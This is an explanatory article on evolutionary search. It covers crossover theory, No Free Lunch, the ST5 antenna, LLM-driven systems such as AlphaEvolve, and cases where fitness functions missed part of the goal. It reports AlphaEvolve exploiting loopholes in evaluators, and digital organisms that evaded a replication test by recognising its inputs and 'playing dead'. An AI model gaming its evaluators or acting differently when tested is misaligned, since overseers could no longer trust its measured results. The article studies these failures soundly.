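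Sudholt also tested a Royal Road function with 1,000 bits in blocks of five. A genetic algorithm with only two candidates beat the one-parent algorithm at all but very low mutation rates. Unlike the one in the 1990s experiments, this algorithm never discards its best candidate, and it breaks ties in favour of candidates with the fewest duplicates, which keeps different blocks available for crossover. But when each bit adds a different random amount to the score, two different candidates almost never tie, and the algorithm behaves exactly like the one-parent version. A population of five with uniform crossover was still faster in those tests.

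Crossover can make a much larger difference on problems where the score falls on the way to the best solution. In the Jump problem, the score rises with the number of 1s until only k 0s remain, then drops sharply and recovers only at the string of all 1s. With n = 100 and k = 4, a string with 96 ones scores 100, one with 97 scores 3, and the optimum scores 104. To reach the optimum from a string with 96 ones, mutation has to flip exactly the four remaining 0s at once, which happens about once in 260 million attempts. If two such strings have their 0s in different places, uniform crossover picks the 1 at all eight positions where they differ about once in 256 attempts.

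Two such parents are hard to obtain, because a population tends to fill with near copies of the same string. Earlier proofs for ordinary genetic algorithms improved on the mutation-only time, of order n^k, by a factor of only about n. Opris and Antipov (2026), in *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, analysed an algorithm that regularly crosses the two most different candidates in the population. They proved that it needs at most on the order of k · 4^k · n · log n scorings. With n = 100, k = 4 and constant factors ignored, that is under a million, compared with 100 million for n^k. Their proof also contradicts a common belief that crossover either does not affect diversity or reduces it. In this algorithm, mutation occasionally produces a pair that is farther apart than any before, and crossover then creates more pairs at the same distance, so the population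 is less likely to lose the added diversity.

In most problems, crossover has to help many times during a run, but each success uses up some of the diversity it depends on. When a child of uniform crossover replaces one parent, it differs from the other parent in only half as many bits, on average, as the replaced parent did. Lengler and Offermann (2025), in *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover*, designed an algorithm that reduces this loss. When one candidate is better than the other, the algorithm copies a small random share of the better one's bits to the weaker one, repeating this until the weaker one improves. On LeadingOnes, which counts the 1s before the first 0 in a string of n bits, standard genetic algorithms need on the order of n² scorings. The new algorithm needs about n^(5/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor and constants, this is 100,000 scorings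 instead of a million for 1,000 bits. In tests on other problems, the algorithm was competitive but not always the best.

Opris (2026), in *On the Impact of Crossover in Many-Objective Optimization*, extended the analysis to NSGA-III, a widely used genetic algorithm for problems with several competing scores. Crossover speeds up the search on a many-objective version of Jump, and the proved speed-up is exponential when the gap k is nearly as large as the string length allows. Such proofs concern test problems whose structure is fully known. Carvalho Pinto and Doerr concede that practitioners often dismiss these proofs as useless, partly because people use evolutionary algorithms on problems too messy to analyse.

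### No Free Lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready's No Free Lunch theorem shows that all search algorithms, including random search, perform equally well when averaged over all possible objective functions. This comparison counts each candidate only once, even if an algorithm evaluates it repeatedly.

If every possible fitness function is equally likely, the scores a search has already seen don't help it choose which candidate to try next. Suppose there are three candidates, a, b and c, and each can score 0 or 1, which gives eight possible fitness functions. If a search tries a and finds that it scores 1, four functions remain possible. Candidate b scores 1 in two of them, and so does c, so the search has no reason to prefer either. The same is true in larger problems, so breeding from the worst candidates works as well as breeding from the best when results are averaged over all possible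 functions.

The theorem still allows genetic algorithms to do better than guessing on the problems people want to solve. Almost all of the functions it averages over give similar strings unrelated scores. But a small change to a bridge or a robot's gait usually changes its performance only a little, so a search that stays near good candidates has an advantage. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* derives the exact conditions under which all algorithms perform equally well and concludes that one cannot expect them to hold in general. For functions of real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the equality fails except in a few extreme cases with little practical importance.

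The theorem still matters for anyone who claims that an algorithm is good. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that such a claim depends on which problems are likely to come up, and that many published results leave this assumption unstated. If a method wins on ten benchmarks, its success elsewhere depends on how similar the other problems are to those ten. *No Free Lunch Theorem and Bayesian probability theory* (2013) draws the practical lesson that a designer needs some prior knowledge of the problem as well as the scores. In a genetic algorithm, that knowledge goes into the encoding and the operators, which Altenberg also identified as the source of the method's power.

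### Local optima and deceptive landscapes

Researchers often picture a problem as a *fitness landscape*, in which similar candidates lie close together and height represents a candidate's score. Vié and colleagues call a landscape smooth if it has a single peak, and rugged if it has many peaks or a high peak surrounded by low ground. A search can get stuck on a local optimum, a peak that is not the highest.

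Whether a candidate is stuck depends on the changes the algorithm can make. The peaks of the curve x + |sin(32x)| from the first section are about 0.098 apart, so a mutation that adds that distance moves a search from one peak to the next, which is higher. Altenberg gives a similar example with more than 500 peaks, most of which disappear when the mutation step matches the spacing of the waves. The designer has to know the spacing to choose such a step.

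In a *deceptive* landscape, the score leads the search away from the best solution. For example, suppose a four-bit string scores one point for each 0, except that 1111 scores 5. The best string is 1111, but among the rest, strings with more 0s score higher. A schema that fixes one, two or three bits at 0 also has a higher average score, taken over all matching strings, than the schema that fixes the same bits at 1.

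| Fixed bits | Schema with 0s | Average score | Schema with 1s | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `0***` | 2.5 | `1***` | 2.125 |
| 2 | `00**` | 3 | `11**` | 2.25 |
| 3 | `000*` | 3.5 | `111*` | 3 |

If the building-block hypothesis describes how the search works, the search will assemble 0000, which scores 4. With only 16 possible strings this hardly matters, because mutation will soon find 1111. In a 100-bit string made of 25 such blocks, mutation can turn a block from 0000 to 1111 in one step only by flipping those four bits together and leaving the other 96 unchanged. That is as unlikely as the jump from 96 ones to 100 in the Jump problem.

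Stronger selection makes this failure worse because it removes the low-scoring strings that lie between 0000 and 1111. Weakening or even reversing the preference for high scores can help. Opris and Antipov cite a proof by Corus and colleagues that a mutation-only algorithm can avoid getting stuck in local optima if it favours its worst candidates as parents.

Novelty search takes this idea further by selecting for new behaviour and ignoring the score. In the four-bit problem, a candidate's behaviour could be defined as its number of 1s. Starting from copies of 0000, the search would favour a string with one 1, then strings with two and three, and finally 1111. Each step needs a single flip, and the low scores along the way make no difference. The search also has only five behaviours to try.

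With 25 blocks, the same description would record the number of 1s in each block, giving 5^25 (about 3 × 10^17) possible behaviours. Almost every new string would count as novel, and the search would have little chance of reaching the best one. A coarser description, such as the total number of 1s, has only 101 possible values and would again lead the population step by step to the string of all 1s. But a designer would need to know that the best string lies at one end of that scale to choose this description with confidence.

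## What has evolutionary search achieved?

The theorists in the previous section already knew the best solutions to the problems they studied. Nobody knows the best possible antenna or the best way to pack 26 circles into a square, so engineers and mathematicians compare an evolved solution with the best earlier one.

### The ST5 antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission launched three satellites, each about half a metre across, to measure how solar activity affects Earth's magnetosphere. Each satellite carried two antennas. A contractor designed one type by conventional methods, and a group at NASA's Ames Research Center evolved another.

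Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved an antenna that had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder 15.24 centimetres high and wide. At all angles between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions (a gain of at least 0 decibels). Its standing wave ratio, which rises above 1 as the antenna reflects more of the signal, had to stay below 1.2 when transmitting and 1.5 when receiving.

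The genotype was a list of building instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle", and the phenotype was the bent wire they produced. The search tried to minimize a fitness function that multiplied three penalties: one for the standing wave ratio, one for shortfalls in gain, and one for the number of directions in which the gain was below the minimum. The penalty for the standing wave ratio stopped falling once the ratio was below 1.1, so sacrificing gain for a ratio better than the mission needed had no benefit.

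The first design, with four identical arms, took about 10 hours of computing, according to SpaceNews. During flight testing the mission moved to a lower orbit, and the antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 decibels within 40 degrees of the vertical. A symmetrical four-armed antenna sends no signal straight up, so the group changed the encoding to a single unbranched arm. They also replaced the penalty for weak directions with one for uneven gain, because the satellites spin about 40 times a minute. Within a month they had a new prototype, a wire resembling a crumpled paper clip, and it met the requirements in a test chamber. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006, and NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes the antenna as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

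On a mock-up of the satellite, two of the contractor's antennas reached an efficiency of 38%, one of each type reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%. The published gain measurements are for a different evolved design from the one that flew. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the contractor's. These figures compare evolution with one conventional design, not with a simpler search using the same simulator, which might have done as well. For a later satellite, Linden and colleagues combined an evolutionary algorithm with a hill climber.

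### Unexpected ways to move

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues used evolutionary search to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. They ran MAP-Elites in simulation, scoring each gait by its walking speed and classifying it by six features, the share of time each foot spent on the ground. Dividing each feature into five levels gave 5^6 = 15,625 cells, and the search filled about 13,000 of them.

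MAP-Elites found a gait even for a cell that required all six feet to stay off the ground, which the team had assumed would stay empty. The simulated robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues explain that the measurement excluded the first few tenths of a second, when the robot was still on its feet. The gait was a valid solution because the team wanted as many different ways of walking as possible.

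After being damaged, the physical robot used the map to find a new gait. It tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured its speed, and revised the predictions for that gait and similar ones. It stopped when a gait's measured speed exceeded 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait in the map. Cully and colleagues tested four kinds of damage, including an unpowered leg and two missing legs. The robot typically recovered in 66 seconds after eight trials, although some runs took more than two minutes. Its new gaits had median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, while a standard hand-designed gait reached only 0.03 to 0.05 on the damaged robot.

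This result depended on the map. A standard trial-and-error method that searched the gait's 36 parameters directly found no gait that worked. An ordinary genetic algorithm would have returned one fast gait for an undamaged robot, which might have been useless after the robot lost a leg.

In another experiment described by Lehman and colleagues, researchers used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to many places on a table. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the search found movements in which the arm hit the box at just the right angle to force the gripper's fingers apart, so that they gripped the box. The arm could then carry it to a wide range of positions. This met the stated task but defeated the purpose of disabling the gripper, and Lehman and colleagues do not count it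 among what they call legitimate solutions.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook design steers with small corrections to the left and right, but many of the evolved robots instead spun in loops that drifted towards the light. Spinning was easier to find because far more settings of the robot's connections produce it than produce well-balanced steering. It was also more robust, as spinning robots still worked at high speed, tolerated differences between individual machines and were less likely to get stuck in corners.

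### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

The genetic programming described earlier changes programs at random, and most random changes to ordinary code break it. In *language-model-driven evolution*, a language model writes the changes instead. The best-known systems are FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind.

The user supplies a program that produces candidate solutions and an evaluator that scores them. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) gives the simple example of placing N equal circles in a square and making them as large as possible. The program, which the search evolves, proposes the centres of the circles. The fixed evaluator calculates the largest radius at which no circle overlaps another or crosses an edge of the square, and returns that radius as the score.

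```
score the starting program and store it in a database
repeat until the budget runs out:
    pick some of the better programs in the database
    write a prompt that contains them and any advice from the user
    ask a language model for a changed program
    run the new program and score its output
    store the new program with its score
return the best program found
```

In FunSearch, the database of programs is the population, and choosing programs for the prompt is selection. When a prompt contains several programs, the model can combine their ideas, so it performs crossover as well as mutation. FunSearch also splits its database into separate groups, called islands, so that copies of one successful program do not take over the whole population. The language model does not change during a run, so it can build on earlier discoveries only because the prompt contains them.

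The two systems differ mainly in scale, as a comparison in Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, shows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one Python function of up to 10–20 lines | a whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score a program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors |
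| Model outputs per run | millions | thousands |
| Language model | small; larger ones gave no benefit | benefits from the strongest available |
| Scores | one | one or several |

### Evolving a construction or a search for one

Suppose a mathematician wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible, but no loops of three or four links. A simple local search adds and removes links one at a time. Each step takes almost no time or computing power, while a call to a language model takes a lot of both.

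Evolving a program that builds the network can still be worthwhile. The best network for this problem, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, is highly regular, so a short program can describe it. Many different programs produce it, which gives the search many chances to find one. A local search can get stuck on irregular networks, but these often have no short description, so a search among programs is less likely to end at them.

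Georgiev and colleagues usually took a different approach, which they call search mode. Each evolved program is a search method. It has a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far, and it is scored on the best construction it finds. One call to the language model can lead to millions of trials that each take little computation. Programs that explore widely tend to do well early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments tend to do better later. The final construction may come from a long chain of such programs, which makes the process hard to interpret, but mathematicians can still check and study the construction itself.

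Georgiev and colleagues also used a generalizer mode, in which one program has to produce a construction for every size of a problem. The evaluator tests it on many sizes. This is harder, but a successful program can reveal a pattern for mathematicians to try to prove.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result on most, beat it on several and fell short on others. On average, setting up a problem took no more than a few hours.

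One success concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a complete line in every direction. The question is how few points such a set needs in a finite grid with p points along each side, where arithmetic wraps around at the prime number p. For three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5 this is 53 of the grid's 125 points. The two leading terms were already known, so the improvement is in the smaller ones. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, proved the formula, and another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was beyond AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. The four-dimensional construction was close to one in the literature, although nobody had given that paper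 to AlphaEvolve.

A related problem is to find small Nikodym sets, in which every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's first three-dimensional construction was too complicated for Deep Think to analyse easily. The mathematicians simplified it, added ideas from probability and produced a construction better than both AlphaEvolve's and the best previously known.

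Advice made a large difference on the two-dimensional version, which uses a grid of q² points, where q is the square of a prime. Without hints, AlphaEvolve could leave out only about q log q points. When the researchers told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how, it soon found constructions that did so. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that means leaving out about a million points instead of about 94,000. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

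The form of the score also mattered. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another. A score based on the distances between the cylinders led to faster and better results than counting the touching pairs. The distance score improves with each small step toward contact, while the count changes only when a pair touches. AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled when no smooth score was available. Georgiev and colleagues think it is best at finding constructions within reach of known ideas, and probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. AlphaEvolve also exploited loopholes in some evaluators, which a later section covers.

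A stronger language model was not always worth its price. On one inequality, a cheaper model needed only twice as many calls as the stronger one, though its price was about 15 times lower for input and 30 times lower for output. It beat the published bound for a few dollars. However, the cheaper model could not find the most elaborate Nikodym constructions. Some runs that mixed models did better than runs with only the strongest one, perhaps because a weaker model adds variety.

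### Results from 2026

In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to settle three previously unknown Zarankiewicz numbers. The Zarankiewicz number Z(m, n, 3, 3) is the largest number of 1s that a grid of m rows and n columns can contain without any three rows and three columns having 1s at all nine crossings.

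Every evolved program had to produce two grids. The first scored one point for each 1, and this total was doubled if it equalled the best so far or quadrupled if it beat that record. The second grid could break the rule, and it scored up to half a point for having fewer violations than expected for its number of 1s, so nearly valid grids received some credit.

The search found an 11 × 21 grid with 116 ones, an 11 × 22 grid with 121 and a 12 × 22 grid with 132. Other mathematicians had already proved that these grids could not hold more, so the three values are now exact. Bhan and colleagues also found lower bounds for 41 other grid sizes, at $15 to $30 per size. They know of no earlier published lower bounds to compare these with. When run on seven sizes with known maximums, the search reached the maximum for four, which suggests that some of the 41 new bounds can be improved.

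Bhan and colleagues also report that Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve lower bounds on seven Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network can be before it must contain certain patterns. Bérczi applied AlphaEvolve to three open conjectures in combinatorics. About ten runs on each, lasting from a few hours to two days, produced explicit algorithms and new conjectures but no proofs.

Language models also find new mathematics without an evolutionary loop. For *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) collected 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers a computer can check. They prompted models directly for solutions, and GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced three new results. Their survey of other work from mid-2026 includes bigger discoveries, such as a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture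 in three dimensions by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When an evolutionary system produces a good result, the language model may therefore have contributed more than the evolution.

### How much does evolution contribute?

To test this, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, with two methods that do not select parents by score. Independent sampling asks a language model for many separate programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine problems that AlphaEvolve had tackled. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six.

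ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck may explain some of these results. AlphaEvolve also remained far ahead on one of the nine problems, though probably with a much larger budget. That problem was the kissing number in 11 dimensions, which is the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve reached 593, compared with 438 for both sampling methods and 402 for ShinkaEvolve.

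How the problem was formulated affected results more than the choice of method did. For one bound from Fourier analysis, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and the three methods Gideoni and colleagues tested had all improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482. Prompts also affected results. ShinkaEvolve matched its published result on circle packing in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three without them.

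Keeping the best program does help on some problems. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tests a method that stores a single program. In each round, a language model writes 64 or 512 edits of the program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as well. The method is similar to the one-parent algorithm from the previous section, but uses a language model instead of random mutation.

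On packing 26 circles in a square, hill sampling clearly beat repeated sampling, which edits the original program every time. It also produced the best single result on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where the goal is to minimize the largest overlap between a function and shifted copies of its complement. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers, the methods did about equally well, and all scored below AlphaEvolve. The starting program for that problem searched only numbers below 250, while the best known sets can contain numbers in the millions. A later run with a different language model, no starting program and a hint about the right kind of set came within 1% of AlphaEvolve's score.

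Beck and colleagues then added other standard evolutionary techniques to their search on the Erdős problem, including several parents, separate subpopulations and a preference for programs unlike the others. None significantly improved the score, and most lowered it. Their circle-packing total of 2.6359830849 was a record among published methods, but it beat the previous record by less than 0.00000001, which is little evidence about which method is better.

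Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested this machinery on a much larger scale, comparing 30 search procedures on three mathematical problems with four language models and more than 3.1 million model outputs. The baseline always edited the best program found so far. The strongest alternative did this 80% of the time and otherwise edited a randomly chosen earlier program. Its advantage over the baseline would look significant on its own (p = 0.023), but among 30 procedures a few will do well by luck, and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.678. The full OpenEvolve procedure, with its islands and a MAP-Elites archive, ranked lowest.

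These results cast doubt on the value of a large, varied population, at least in short runs. Gupta and colleagues allowed between 160 and 1,600 programs per run, which may be too few for variety to help. The results do not show that selection is useless, because the baseline also selects the best program. Selection among whole searches did improve scores. When they started 12 runs with different procedures and stopped the weakest in stages, the average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five complete runs of the baseline with the same total budget.

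Some developers of more elaborate systems report large gains. *LEVI* (2026) reports that, with the same model, a better-designed search needed up to 15 times fewer samples than other methods. *EvoX* (2026) reports that a system that also evolves its own search strategy outperformed other evolutionary systems on 96% of the paper's mathematical and systems benchmarks.

Such rankings can depend on how many runs each system gets. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran EvoX, OpenEvolve and a third system, AdaEvolve, 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud servers, EvoX ranked last on the expected score of a single run but first on the best of 40, while OpenEvolve dropped from second place to last place. Longer runs did not always help. On one scheduling task, EvoX did best with 32 runs of 60 iterations,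 and the remaining iterations added nothing. Papers in this field usually report one to three runs per method, which is often too few to identify the better method.

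## What happens when the fitness function leaves out part of the goal?

When the ST5 mission moved to a lower orbit, the engineers changed the antenna's fitness function to match the new requirement before they ran the search again. In the cases below, the designers learned that their fitness function left out part of the goal only when they saw what evolved. The evaluator calculated the scores correctly, but a candidate could score well without doing what the designers wanted.

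### Falling instead of walking

Karl Sims wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could travel over land. In his work published in 1994, each creature was a set of connected blocks with a small neural network that controlled its joints, and the search evolved the body and the network together. A creature's score was its average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motions, but Lehman and colleagues recount that the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some turned somersaults, which carried them farther.

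Falling moves a body across the ground. If a rigid pole topples without its foot slipping, its centre lands half the pole's height from where it started. A pole twice as tall therefore travels twice as far, and almost any mutation that lengthens the body raises the score. Walking requires several joints to push in a workable order, so the first mutations towards it may not raise the score.

Sims fixed the problem by starting each trial without friction or muscle forces and measuring only after the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go. Tall creatures had already fallen by then, so their height no longer helped. The search then produced creatures that shuffled, hopped or moved like inchworms. Sims took the same precaution in a later contest in which two creatures competed for control of a cube, because a creature could otherwise do well by toppling onto it.

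### A repair that led to a second exploit

Peter Krcah later used a different simulator to breed creatures that jumped as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. This usually produced real jumpers, about 15 centimetres tall, that rose about 7 centimetres off the ground. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that never moved. If weight is spread evenly along the body, a 15-centimetre jumper's centre of gravity peaks at about 14.5 centimetres, so any motionless tower taller than 29 centimetres scores higher.

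Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had been closest to the ground at the start, so a motionless tower gained nothing. But some runs produced extremely tall creatures that appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. When Krcah watched them, he saw that each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. Instead of jumping, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The foot was the block that had started lowest, so a longer pole meant a higher score.

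Both scores rewarded tall bodies as well as high jumps. A better score would measure the height of whichever block is lowest at each moment, because a tower always has a block on the ground and a somersaulting creature soon has its head there. Sims had scored jumping by the maximum height of a creature's lowest part, which avoids both exploits if the program identifies the lowest part again at every step.

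### Lenses and rocks that no expert would propose

For a 1990 conference, lens designers competed to find the best four-element system with a focal length of 100 millimetres, using the same glass for every element. Lambda Research's *MQUARTET.LEN*, a description of the best design, reports that the top five of the 44 entries were essentially the same, which led to speculation that nobody could do better. In *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (2007), Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues applied evolutionary search to lens design. One evolved solution to the conference problem performed twice as well as the designs that people had thought optimal. It satisfied the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

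A single line setting a maximum thickness would exclude that design. The knowledge missing from a geological search was harder to express. In *Evolutionary Algorithms as fitness function debuggers*, Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues (1999) tried to work out what lay underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. Each candidate was a possible arrangement of rocks. The fitness function was a standard geological criterion based on how well the recorded waves line up if that arrangement is correct.

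The search found arrangements with very high scores, and the experimenters were delighted until an expert examined the results. The arrangements were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and the expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them. Geologists had presumably used the criterion only to compare arrangements that already looked like real ground, but the search also tried arrangements that no geologist would have drawn.

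Marc Schoenauer, one of the researchers, kept working on the problem. *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification* explains that geologists rely on common-sense assumptions, which the algorithm has to account for explicitly. Duquet and Schoenauer (2008), in *Automatic wave-equation migration velocity inversion using multiobjective evolutionary algorithms*, built in two such assumptions: waves travel faster at greater depth, and their speed changes slowly along a layer. These assumptions also helped the search converge faster.

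### Networks that did not need to learn

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks to study *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old knowledge when it learns something new. The networks' connections could change during a simulated agent's lifetime. Each agent met a series of objects and received a reward for eating food or a punishment for eating poison. In every generation, the researchers randomly chose which objects were edible so that the networks could not evolve with the answers built in. An agent should therefore have had to learn them from experience.

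The best networks had almost no connections or internal neurons, and they ignored most of their sensor input. Lehman and colleagues compare them to a blind person who can identify poisonous mushrooms by colour. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could choose correctly every time by reversing its response after each reward, without using any information about the object in front of it.

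The scores did not reveal this, because a network that had learned which objects were edible would also have chosen correctly. The researchers found the shortcut only by examining how the networks worked. They fixed it by presenting the objects in random order. If half the objects are food, an agent that alternates is then right about half the time, no better than guessing.

### Organisms that stopped replicating during a test

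Claus Wilke, Charles Ofria and colleagues worked with *digital organisms*, short computer programs that copy themselves and sometimes mutate. Organisms that replicate faster leave more descendants, without a fitness function to rank them. The system runs an organism faster if it performs certain tasks with the numbers it receives as input. The researchers studied high mutation rates, at which a slow replicator can outcompete a fast one if mutations do it less harm. Caltech reports that they called this "survival of the flattest".

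Ofria wanted to study this robustness separately from the benefits of performing tasks, so he tried to prevent organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He had the system stop at every mutation and run the new organism alone in a separate test environment, to see how fast it copied itself. The system then deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, but later began to rise.

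Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. They passed the test and then replicated faster in the main environment, where the inputs were different. In an earlier account to Discover (2005), Ofria said the organisms stopped processing numbers when they received the test inputs. Either response would have let them pass, because the system deleted only mutants that replicated faster than their parents.

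He first tried to fix this by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment, so that the organisms could no longer use them to recognize the test. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time, and one that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing. A mutant had to pass only once, and then it and its unmutated descendants could keep benefiting from the task.

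Tracking replication rates along each line of descent finally solved the problem. The system deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors, so a single lucky measurement was no longer enough to escape deletion.

These organisms, which people describe as playing dead, needed no intention to deceive and no knowledge of the test. Suppose that 1,000 different mutations would make an organism faster, 999 of them with any input and one only when the inputs differ from those in the test. Ofria's rule deletes the 999 because the test detects their improvement, and it keeps the one. If that mutant's line then grows 10% faster per generation than its neighbours, its numbers relative to theirs rise about 14,000-fold in 100 generations, enough to take over a population of several thousand.

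### Hens selected for laying eggs alone

Animal breeders can also select on a measure that leaves out part of the goal. A breeder who wants more eggs can cage each hen alone, count her eggs, and breed from the best layers. But commercial cages in the United States typically hold five to nine hens, and hens can injure or kill one another by pecking. The egg count from a hen caged alone doesn't include her effect on cage-mates.

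*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes an experiment that compared three lines of hens from the same commercial stock. The company had continued to select one line for productivity in single-bird cages for about 20 years. A control line descended from a sample taken at the start of that period and had bred at random. Muir had bred the third line by *group selection*, which keeps or rejects whole families according to how they perform together in a cage. The researchers put hens from each line in both single-bird and 12-bird cages.

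| Line | Egg output in single-bird cages | Deaths by 58 weeks of age in 12-bird cages |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial, selected individually | highest | 89% |
| Group-selected | middle | 20% |
| Control | lowest | 54% |

When housed alone, the commercial hens laid the most eggs, so individual selection had worked by its own measure. In the 12-bird cages, the group-selected hens laid the most, and the commercial hens died at a far higher rate than the controls. These death rates are higher than a farm would normally see, because farms trim hens' beaks and dim the lights to limit pecking. The experiment used untrimmed hens in full light to show the full extent of the behaviour.

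In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) reports that annual mortality among group-selected hens in shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as for control hens that lived alone. Most of this improvement came by the third generation. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year over the same period, largely because the hens survived longer.

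A formula from animal genetics shows how a higher individual score can mean fewer eggs from the whole cage. Let D be the effect of a hen's genes on her own output and S their effect on the output of each cage-mate. In a cage of n hens, the total effect is

T = D + (n − 1) · S.

Suppose a gene increases a hen's own output by 10 eggs a year but reduces the output of each cage-mate by 2. In a cage of 12, the total effect is 10 − 11 × 2 = −12 eggs. If breeders test each hen in a single-bird cage, they see only the gain of 10, so their selection makes the gene more common. With group selection, they measure the output of the whole cage, which also includes the loss.

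Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, give the condition under which selecting the best individuals makes a trait worse. If cage-mates are unrelated, this happens when

Var(D) + (n − 1) · Cov(D, S) < 0,

which means that genes that are good for their carrier tend to do enough harm to the others. The condition does not always hold. Ellen and colleagues used genetic measurements from two populations of hens to predict the effect of selecting individuals for longer survival in shared cages. In a purebred population, survival would rise by 9.7 days per generation. In a crossbred population, where D and S had a strong enough negative relationship, it would fall by 8.1 days. Group selection would raise survival in both, although selecting whole families also increases inbreeding.

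Experiments on other animals have produced similar reversals. When researchers selected individual flour beetles to increase population size, the next generation's population was smaller. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* reports that researchers selected two lines of Japanese quail for body weight at six weeks. One line's score counted only D, and the other's counted T. Over 23 cycles of selection, the first line gained no weight and its deaths increased by an average of 0.32 per hatch. The second gained an average of 0.52 grams per hatch. The quail provide more direct evidence than the hens, because the two quail lines differed in the breeders' score, while the commercial hens had also been selected for many more years than the other two hen lines.

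### Why designers miss these exploits

Lehman and colleagues argue that experts leave some conditions out of a fitness function because the solutions that violate them are too ridiculous to come to mind. For example, lens designers do not consider lenses 20 metres thick, and geologists assume that the ground has some order. Lehman and colleagues also warn against hindsight bias. After learning that Sims's creatures fell, it is easy to see that his score rewarded falling, but that does not mean it was easy to predict.

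An exploit is often easier for a search to reach than the goal. Sims's creatures could grow taller in small steps, and a network that alternates needs fewer connections than one that learns. Ofria's organisms may be an exception, since responding differently to particular numbers seems more complicated than replicating faster, but the system deleted the ones that replicated faster. A repair can likewise block one exploit and leave the search to find another that is harder to recognise. Krcah's motionless towers were obvious failures, but the somersaulting creatures' scores looked like a large improvement.

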